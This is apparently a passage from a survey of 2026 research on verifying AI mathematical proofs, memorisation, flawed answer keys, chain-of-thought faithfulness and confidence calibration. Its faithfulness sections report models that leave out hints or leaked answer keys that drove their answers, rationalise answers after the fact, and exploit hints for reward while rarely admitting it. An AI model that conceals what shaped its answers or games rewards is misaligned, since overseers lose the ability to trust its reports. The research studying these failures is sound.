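*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human graders on three sets of Olympiad-level proofs. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. Models rejected many correct proofs when the prompt required strict step-by-step grading, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

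Naik and colleagues found two common ways graders passed flawed proofs. Some repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. Others filled in a missing argument and graded the proof as if it had included that argument. One of their prompts uses this second habit: it has the model repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair was substantial. They combined twelve gradings from this and other prompts, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the gradings were approvals. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the three sets.

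The voting rule determines which mistakes a panel of graders makes. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if all eight checking passes approve it, because a single pass can easily miss a subtle flaw. If each pass independently approved a correct proof 95% of the time, all eight would approve only 66% of correct proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring unanimity made acceptances more trustworthy than majority voting did, but rejected more correct proofs.

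In practice, repeated checks by the same model are not independent, since it can miss the same persuasive error each time. When Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks by gpt-oss-20B, its score hardly changed. Letting the model reason for longer on a single check raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9.

Experts also disagree, which limits how well any grader can match them. On graph theory proofs, *GTBench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 to 0.57 between two experts and 0.48 to 0.64 between a model and individual experts. The model was about as close to the experts as they were to each other. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants gave students' solutions the same quality rating 87% of the time, but a model and the graduate assistants agreed 67% of the time. The model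 often found real mistakes but penalised them more heavily, and it sometimes marked students down for taking a different approach from the instructor.

Models checking research-level proofs in an unfamiliar field may accept invalid proofs or fail to verify valid ones. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that formal-sounding "pseudoproofs" can easily mislead models unfamiliar with the field. In another case, a checker failed to verify a proof because it was unfamiliar with the field's convention of assuming a certain condition.

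### What code and formal proof can guarantee

A model can avoid arithmetic slips by writing a program for a computer to run. The program `20 - 4*3` will always give 8. But if the model misreads a price of 3 as 2, it will write `20 - 4*2`, and the computer will give 12. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) describes this weakness and adds that ordinary written reasoning may still recover from a misreading that a program would carry through to the end.

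A proof assistant such as Lean checks the logic as well as the arithmetic. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that the proof follows from Lean's rules and the stated assumptions. If the kernel accepts a complete proof, the formal theorem holds given those assumptions, however long or unfamiliar the argument. But Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of an unfinished part, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found one of these placeholders in a proof that their system labelled correct.

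Lean does not check whether the assumptions are true. It would accept the earlier argument that sotorasib blocks KRAS G12D if it were given the invented rule about first drugs as an assumption.

Nor does Lean check that the formal theorem means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (The interval from 0 to 1, including both ends, is a compact set.) The paper compares three formal versions:

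- One states the theorem correctly, including the condition that the set is not empty.
- One omits that condition, which makes it false, since a function on an empty set has no maximum.
- One states, in effect, that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true, because the second point can be the same as the first.

All three are well-formed Lean statements, so they would all pass a test that checks only whether they compile. The second could not be proved, because it is false. But the third has a very easy proof, which Lean would accept. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original, which is much less work than checking a long proof but requires understanding both languages.

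Even when the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the formal proof may not follow the written argument. If a model writes a flawed proof of a true theorem, a translator could find a different proof that works, and Lean's acceptance of it would not show whether the original reasoning was valid. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) addresses this by splitting written geometry proofs into parts and formalising each part separately. *FaithformBench* (2026) points out that a good translation of an invalid step must also be invalid, so a translator that quietly fixes mistakes has the same fault as a grader that repairs a proof before approving it.

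Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use Lean to label the steps of ordinary written proofs. A model writes each step in both English and Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version works. The steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as wrong. A second model tries to filter out failures caused only by Lean's syntax.

When Claude Opus 5 audited an early sample, it disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled wrong. Lean's rejections were much weaker evidence than its approvals because a sound step can fail when the model translates it badly. The researchers then removed the least reliable kinds of failure, but Opus still judged 13 of 30 rejected steps to be sound in each of the two largest remaining categories. Even noisy labels of this kind are useful. Training on the filtered labels raised a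 4-billion-parameter checker's score on IMO-GradingBench to 66.4%, compared with 57.0% for the same model trained on human labels.

### Derived or remembered?

A model may give a correct answer, and even a correct derivation, because the problem was in its training data. Researchers test for this by changing the problem. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how two kinds of change can reveal memorisation. If an edit alters the problem's meaning, the answer should change, but a model relying on memory may still give the old one. A paraphrase should not change the answer, but the model may fail to match the new wording to a problem it has memorised.

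If Ana's pens now cost £4 and a model still answers £8, it is probably repeating a memorised answer. Renaming her Ben, or adding that two of the pens are blue, should not change the answer. GSM-Symbolic, a test from 2024, makes such changes to the names and numbers in grade-school maths problems. Leading models now solve these problems easily, but researchers still use the test to compare methods. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, having the model write a Python program was the method least robust to these changes.

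Testing current models requires harder problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished physics problems from experts, who often took a calculation from a recent paper and changed it so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem is to find the Page time of a four-dimensional black-hole model, which is roughly when the black hole starts to release the information it holds. The published calculation uses five dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved the problem.

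GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access and 46 without it. Since many of the problems rely on formulas from the literature, Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised much of that literature. A model can still reason with what it has memorised, by recalling a formula and then working out how to apply it to a new case. Some of the experts had used AI tools on their problems, so the researchers can't rule out that a few solutions had leaked into training data.

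A model that scores lower after superficial changes to a problem may only have fragile reasoning. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) argues instead that a model that truly understands a problem should withstand such changes. Suppose a model gets each step of a four-step problem right 97% of the time, and distracting details reduce this to 94%. Its score would fall from 89% to 78% even if it had memorised nothing. People also make more mistakes when a problem contains irrelevant details, even though they can reason.

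When a model's accuracy drops on altered problems, its wrong answers are better evidence of the cause than the size of the drop. Repeating the original answer after the numbers have changed, or using a five-dimensional formula in four dimensions, suggests recall. Scattered arithmetic errors suggest unreliable reasoning. These tests measure how a model behaves over many problems, and a single unchanged answer isn't enough to tell whether the model derived it.

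### When the answer key is wrong

Many of these tests depend on reference answers, which can also be mistaken. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had written those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every case. It still failed one problem, which asks for an equation that would produce a given curve and which no model solved. The test compares only final answers, so it doesn't show that every step of Astra's working was valid.

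In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in six existing physics tests. Physicists examined questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently got wrong and decided whether the fault lay with the model, the automatic grader, or the question and its reference answer. On three tests drawn from public sources, they blamed the model for only 4 of 152 apparent errors. In one case, the grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same value.

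GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in a test called Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after a review by physicists. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the physicists dropped 86 of the 202 questions. They also reviewed only questions that the model seemed to have failed every time, so they would have missed flawed questions on which a wrong answer earned credit.

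Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose that 5% of reference answers are wrong. If a model answers half the questions correctly, only about 5% of its answers that are marked wrong will actually be right. If it answers 98% correctly, about 70% of the answers marked wrong will be right.

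## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A model can write a valid argument that played no part in producing its answer. For example, a model that had memorised the answer to the pen problem, £8, could still write out a correct calculation of Ana's change. Invalid reasoning can also show accurately how an answer was reached, as when a model writes "4 × 3 = 14" and therefore answers £6. A checker can judge validity from the text alone, but reasoning faithfulness depends on what happened inside the model. Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the prompt, the reasoning or the hidden states and seeing whether the answer changes.

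Reading the reasoning is a poor way to find out how a model reached its answer, because models are good at working backwards from an answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), Peng, Chen and colleagues gave a model questions with their answers and had it write reasoning to connect them, a technique for producing training data. When they told the model to hide the answer until the end, fewer of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning, but the answer had more influence on the choice of each token than it did without that instruction. A model can therefore build its reasoning around an answer that it doesn't state until the last line.

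Reasoning is *post-hoc* if the model had settled on its answer before writing the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. A model might reach £8 by the same multiplication and subtraction that it then writes out. But post-hoc reasoning doesn't affect the answer, so there is no strong reason to expect it to match how the model reached that answer.

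### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced one of the main tests in 2023. They added biases to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right option or an answer attributed to an expert. The models' answers followed the bias, while their reasoning gave other explanations and never mentioned it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, uses a version with four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with no hint.
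2. The researcher picks a wrong option at random and adds a hint pointing to it, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. The model answers again. The case counts only if the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is an acknowledgement rate:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all switched answers.

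Suppose that hints on 100 questions lead a model to switch to the hinted option on 40 of them, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those cases. The rate at which the reasoning discloses the hint is 10/40, or 25%.

Some of the 40 answers might have switched to the hinted option by chance. If each question has four options, an answer can also switch to either of the two options that are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. Suppose 8 answers did so, 4 for each option. Then about 4 of the switches to the hinted option were probably also due to chance, leaving 36 caused by the hint. If all 10 mentions are among those 36, the corrected rate is 28%. Young's formula does not correct for chance switches.

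Chen and colleagues carried out the first major test of this kind on reasoning models in 2025, using six types of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

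Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Hints added as text changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size barely predicted its rate. Young also scored the same cases with a second method, in which a program searched for telltale phrases and three other language models voted on any case where it found none.

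| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the prompt gives this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
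| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods differ most on the professor hint, probably because they count different things. The program accepted any phrase such as "the professor said", whereas Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. The program could therefore count reasoning that mentions the professor but claims to reach the same answer independently, while Claude could reject it. The choice of method also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first according to the program, at 98.9%, and seventh according to Claude, at 68.3%.

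Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. Young reported 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the 39% from Chen and colleagues. Young used more explicit hints and looser judging criteria, and the provider may have updated the model between the studies.

Models acknowledge the hint far less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but final answers to multiple-choice questions are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning.

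### Does leaving out a hint make the reasoning false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model's computation involves far more than a few sentences can describe, so any written account is incomplete. A hint might lead a model to reconsider an option and find an argument for it that determines the answer. If the written reasoning gives that argument without mentioning the hint, it is incomplete but accurate.

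One group of researchers first reproduced the usual result. In three small Llama and Gemma models, at least 80% of the answers that switched when a hint was added came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. When the researchers replaced this supposedly unfaithful reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one combination of model and hint. They also retrained models to forget what a single written step states, then had them answer with no written reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

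Zaman and Srivastava also drew up to 128 samples per question to see whether the hint would eventually appear. Among 16 samples that followed the professor hint, Gemma mentioned the professor at least once for nearly 90% of questions. They take this as evidence that the reasoning is often merely incomplete. But a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time, independently on each run, would also do so at least once in 16 runs with a probability of

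1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

The increase is therefore not conclusive. Zaman and Srivastava reply that chance mentions should increase similarly for every type of hint, but extra samples made little difference for hints in tags or visual markers. However, extra samples would also make little difference if the model almost never mentioned those hints. And a mention in one chain of thought doesn't help a person who sees only a different one.

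Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let P(prompt, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer for a given combination of prompt and reasoning. Then

direct effect = P(hinted prompt, original reasoning) − P(original prompt, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(original prompt, new reasoning) − P(original prompt, original reasoning).

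The new reasoning is what the model writes when the prompt includes the hint. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.15. Inserting the new reasoning without the hint instead raises it to 0.40, so the indirect effect is 0.30. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint therefore affected the answers partly through the written reasoning, even though that reasoning didn't mention it.

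This is good evidence that such reasoning can influence the answer, but the omission still matters. Someone who wants to know whether a model copied a leaked answer key needs the fact that the reasoning leaves out, however much the rest of the text influenced the answer. Hint tests measure whether the model discloses a particular influence, which is narrower than reasoning faithfulness but often what an overseer needs to know.

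### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested the reasoning directly by changing it and seeing whether the answer changed too. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. One question states that 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and asks what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. The correct working is 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2%. They made four kinds of change:

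- **Cutting it short.** The model has to answer after none of its reasoning, then after one sentence, then after two, and so on. If it already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the rest is probably post-hoc.
- **Inserting a mistake.** Another model corrupts one sentence, and the original model continues from there. When the 24% became 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. It was clearly using the reasoning.
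- **Rewording it.** Another model paraphrases the beginning without seeing the question. If the original wording carried a hidden code that helped the model, accuracy should fall.
- **Replacing it with dots.** If the extra tokens help only by giving the model more computation, rows of dots should help too.

Rewording hardly affected accuracy, and dots didn't improve it. This suggests that the benefit of reasoning came from its content. The effects of cutting and corrupting the reasoning varied widely between sets of questions. The last two columns below give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

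| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 63% | 11% | 20% |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the logic questions, reasoning changed many answers but improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, so it must have introduced almost as many errors as it corrected. Accuracy gains are therefore a poor measure of whether a model uses its reasoning.

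The mistake test can penalise a model that detects the planted error and still reaches the right answer, because the model appears to have ignored its reasoning. The cutting test can show that a model is able to answer without reasoning, but this doesn't prove that it ignored the reasoning it wrote.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) applied the simplest version of the cutting test to newer models by comparing their answers with and without any reasoning. On 100 grade-school maths problems, reasoning changed 54% of GPT-5.2's answers, 44% of DeepSeek-v3.2's, 27% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 26% of Gemini 3 Flash's. But the figure for Claude rose to 89% when Mehta generated five chains of thought per problem. The test scores each chain separately, so generating more of them should barely affect the average, and a rise this large suggests a fault in the measurement.

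In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models. When the task was to label film reviews positive or negative, a deletion changed GPT-5.4's label 0.1% of the time and o4-mini's 88% of the time. They conclude that o4-mini's reasoning is genuine and GPT-5.4's is decorative. The o4-mini result is hard to believe because, when given only one sentence of its reasoning, the model repeated its original label just 1.6% of the time, while a random guess would match half the time. More likely, o4-mini often failed to give a usable answer to the altered prompt, and the test counted this as a change. The GPT-5.4 result doesn't have this problem, but it shows only that no single sentence was essential, since several sentences may have made the same point.

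### Decoding the answer before the reasoning begins

If a model's answer is determined early, it may be detectable in the model's hidden states before the model writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer in the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is an anachronism for a soldier at Iwo Jima to speak into his iPhone.

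Their probe needs only two averages. The researchers average the hidden states for 500 training questions according to whether the model went on to answer yes or no, and subtract one average from the other:

*w* = average hidden state before "yes" − average hidden state before "no".

For a new question, they measure how closely the hidden state points in the direction of *w*. A closer match predicts "yes".

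The probe predicted the model's eventual answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on sport. On logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped the most, it scored only 0.69 to 0.88. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave a similar result, changing no more than 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

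Even if a probe can predict the model's answer, the answer may not be settled, because the hidden state might contain an early leaning that the reasoning could still overturn. On the anachronism questions, the probe predicted the answers almost perfectly, yet inserting reasoning that implied the opposite conclusion changed 52% to 78% of the answers.

Cox and colleagues therefore tested whether the direction *w* affects the answer. As the model wrote, they added a multiple of *w* to its hidden states to push it towards the wrong answer. This changed more answers than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. In one case, a model had correctly rejected a claim about Lionel Messi's sporting activities. With *w* added, it wrote that he was a basketball player and then accepted the claim.

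GPT-5-mini then classified the reasoning for the changed answers. In a sample of 200, it found at least one false premise in 155. The conclusion followed from the premises in 47 of those and didn't follow in the other 108. Another 40 had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow. Cox and colleagues call the 47 cases "confabulation" and the 108 "hallucination", but this report uses those terms differently. The experiment suggests that invented facts can arise when a model produces premises to support an answer that is already fixed.

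The steering was artificial, though, and strong steering made some of the text incoherent. The researchers also kept adding *w* while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning. On one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, the probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. The evidence that answers are fixed in advance is therefore much stronger for small, older chat models than for models trained to reason.

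### When a model needs its reasoning

The best defence of written reasoning is that a model has to use it on problems it can't otherwise solve. In Lanham and colleagues' tests, reasoning changed the most answers on algebra, where the model did badly without it. On addition problems, whose difficulty they could control, reasoning changed more answers when the sums were harder and when the model was smaller. On seven of their eight sets of ordinary questions, it changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's.

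The low probe scores on logical deduction fit this pattern. So does a finding in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026). Chains of thought on hard competition problems almost always contained a step that significantly changed the likely outcome, while those on easier problems contained one less often. The paper also cites Emmons and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

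How hard a problem is depends on the model. As models improve, they can solve more problems without writing anything down, so a model may need to write out a solution that its successor can skip. Even when a model needs the written reasoning, that reasoning can leave something out. For example, a model may need to write out the multiplication to calculate Ana's change and still not mention that it took the price from a hint.

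### Which steps matter?

Du and colleagues measured the importance of individual steps without altering the text. They stopped a model at the end of each step, had it finish the solution 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is

P(original answer, continuing after the step) − P(original answer, continuing from just before it).

They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed this probability by more than 10 percentage points.

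In one geometry solution, the model wrote two similar remarks suggesting that it might have made an error. The first, about the problem set-up, made no difference. The second, about the coordinates of a point, led it to a sign error and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. A reader would have little reason to expect such different effects.

Language models couldn't reliably tell which steps mattered either. Du and colleagues scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing would score about 0.02 because only about 2% of steps were consequential. Training a model for this task raised its score to 0.28–0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, but only to 0.065–0.10 on solutions with right answers. Random variation in the 50 reruns would limit even a perfect judge to about 0.6. These results come from small Qwen models on mathematics,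 but they suggest caution in using a step-by-step checker to explain an answer. The checker may correctly find that every step is valid without identifying the one that changed the outcome.

A step can score zero here and still be logically necessary. If a model calculates 4 × 3 = 12 on every run, writing that line doesn't change the probability of reaching £8, even though the solution depends on it. A high probability at the start also doesn't prove that the answer is already fixed, because each of the 50 reruns still writes out its own reasoning.

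The same method reveals a problem with hint tests. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a hint suggesting an answer. The share of responses containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. The hint had changed how the model used its reasoning, so hint tests may make reasoning look more post-hoc than it is in ordinary use.

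### Why the measures disagree

Different tests can give opposite results for the same written reasoning because they measure different things. Suppose a prompt suggests that Ana's change is £7, and the model writes a faulty argument for £7 without mentioning the suggestion. The reasoning fails the hint test, which measures whether it discloses the hint. If the model answers £8 when dots replace the argument, the reasoning passes the replacement test, which measures whether the answer depends on the whole text. If the argument makes its key claim twice, deleting either sentence doesn't change the answer, so the reasoning fails the deletion test, which measures whether the answer depends on one sentence.

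Some measures of faithfulness hardly ever apply to the same cases. In Zaman and Srivastava's replacement test, reasoning counts as faithful if the answer changes without it. Their forgetting test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, so it can't be used on most reasoning that passes the replacement test.

Measures of faithfulness can disagree even when they cover the same cases. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two measures on a set of commonsense questions and reports that they gave opposite results on an average of 48% of explanations, ranging from 36% for Mistral-7B to 54% for Llama-70B. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve its score on others, and recommends using several together.

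Similar internal activity doesn't show how the answer was reached either. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning. They then removed the shared features to see how much the answer depended on them. Removing them had an above-median effect on the answer in 54% of the cases with above-median overlap, barely more than the 50% expected if overlap and effect were unrelated.

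*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for comparing what a model says about its behaviour with how it behaves on related inputs. If the price of the pens is decisive according to the model's reasoning, changing the price should change the answer, but changing Ana's name should not. This tests a claim the model made, whereas a hint test looks for an influence that the reasoning left out. The comparison could still miss an unstated influence that the researcher never thought to vary.

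Existing measures of whether a chain of thought is faithful are least helpful when the answer is wrong. Angdembay and Aryal (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested them on chains of thought that annotators had labelled as faithful or post-hoc. On correct answers, the measures scored 0.63 to 0.67 at telling the two apart, and a language-model judge scored 0.83. On incorrect answers, where most of the unfaithful reasoning occurred, no measure did detectably better than chance, and the judge's score fell to 0.68.

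## Do stated confidence and hedging match how often the model is right?

A model can state its confidence in an answer with a number such as "90%" or a word such as "probably". The numbers are usually far too high unless the model is trained to improve them. Such training can bring them much closer to the model's accuracy, but it does little about wrong answers that the model gives every time. Hedges match the model's own uncertainty only loosely, and even a well-chosen hedge does not help unless readers interpret it as intended.

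### Measuring calibration

Researchers measure calibration over many answers, usually with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 at 60% and gets 55 right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, and each group contains half the answers, so

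ECE = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

A perfect score is 0. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, point out that ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If the model had stated 50% for the first 100 answers instead of 90%, the ECE would be the same.

A low ECE also doesn't mean that a model's confidence helps find errors. A model that states 70% for every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0. But because all its answers have the same score, its AUROC is 0.5, and its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. Yona and colleagues use a similar example to argue that calibration alone can't eliminate hallucinations. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can score well on calibration and still make many avoidable errors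 if its confidence never affects what it writes.

The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor ranking. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)².

At 90% confidence, a right answer contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so lower scores are better. Here are the three measures for the model in the worked example and two others, each giving 200 answers:

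| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 100 answers (70 right), 60% on 100 (55 right) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 70% on all 200 answers (140 right) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 95% on 100 answers (95 right), 45% on 100 (45 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The last two models are equally accurate and perfectly calibrated, but the one that varies its confidence has the better Brier score. The overconfident model scores 0.25, the same as it would get by stating 50% every time.

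Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A model that always states its overall accuracy *a* as its confidence scores *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. A model can beat this baseline only by giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

### Three sources of confidence

On a multiple-choice question, researchers can measure a model's confidence using the probability it gives to each option letter. Suppose a model gives "C" a probability of 0.60, the other three letters a total of 0.20, and other tokens the remaining 0.20. Rescaling the four letters' probabilities to sum to 1 makes the confidence in C 0.60/0.80, or 75%. Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers, because a model can word the same answer in many ways.

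P(True) avoids that difficulty by turning any answer into a question with two options. The model writes an answer, then receives a second prompt containing the question and that answer. It judges whether the answer is true or false. The confidence is the probability of "true", rescaled so that the probabilities of "true" and "false" sum to 1.

Both methods need token probabilities, whereas verbalised confidence needs only text, because the model simply states a number such as 85%.

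Token probability and P(True) both help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In tests by Steyvers and colleagues, token probability had an AUROC of about 0.75 on multiple-choice answers by GPT-3.5 and PaLM2. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.78 on short trivia answers by GPT-4o mini. The models and questions differed, so these scores don't show which method is better.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four ways of measuring a model's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, hedging words, and confidence stated as a number. Calibration was better in English than in the other languages. Training models to follow instructions made token probabilities better at separating right answers from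 wrong ones but worse calibrated. It also improved the calibration of stated numbers and hedges.

On free-form questions, a model's stated confidence can be a better guide to whether it is right than its token probabilities. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning model Qwen3-14B on trivia and compared its stated confidence with the average probability of the answer's tokens. Stated confidence had a lower ECE (0.178 against 0.251, where lower is better) and a higher AUROC (0.825 against 0.636, where higher is better). A reasoning model often names its answer in its chain of thought, so when it writes the final answer, it may give those tokens a probability close to 1 even if the answer is wrong.

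### Accuracy or commitment?

Stated confidence might reflect something other than the chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in two stages. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without being told that another decision would follow. It was then shown its answer again and chose either to commit, by showing the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain.

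Kumaran measured how well the stated confidence predicted each outcome and took the difference:

gap = AUROC for the decision to commit or abstain − AUROC for correctness.

The average gap was 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, questions, prompt and confidence format, though one might expect a gap near zero if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. The eight models included GPT-4o, Gemma 4 and four reasoning models. Token probability showed no reliable gap in the 23 combinations where it was available.

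A simple decision rule could explain the gap. If a model commits whenever its stated confidence is at least 80%, that number will predict its decision perfectly, however well it predicts correctness. To rule this out, Kumaran took the four models that did not use reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probability could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. The stated confidence therefore contained information about whether the model would stand by its answer that did not help predict whether the answer was right.

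This conclusion is less certain for reasoning models. The test assumes that token probability is a good measure of the evidence for an answer, but in these models stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability in four of the seven cases where both were available. In every case, the models were also more likely to abstain after wrong answers than after right ones, so whether they committed to an answer did reflect accuracy to some extent.

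Hidden states showed the same pattern. Immediately after Gemma 4 wrote its answer, and before it received the prompt about abstaining, a probe on its hidden state predicted whether it would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for whether the answer was correct reached only about 0.66. When Kumaran then shifted the hidden states along a direction linked to stated confidence, the model's abstention rate changed.

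The format of a stated confidence can also make it useless. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers.

### Training a model to state better numbers

One remedy for overconfidence is to rescale the stated confidence, for example by reporting 70% whenever a model states 90%. This can't improve how the answers are ranked by confidence, and the right adjustment for one set of questions may be wrong for another. Xi and colleagues instead trained a model to state the confidence that a probe estimated from its hidden states.

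1. The model answers each trivia question 20 times, writing a chain of thought and a confidence score.
2. A probe reads the hidden state just before the final answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right.
3. Software replaces the confidence score with the probe's estimate, including wherever the score appears in the chain of thought.
4. A second language model discards examples whose wording doesn't fit the new number.
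5. The researchers train the base version of the original model, the version before it learned to follow instructions, on 10,000 of the edited answers.

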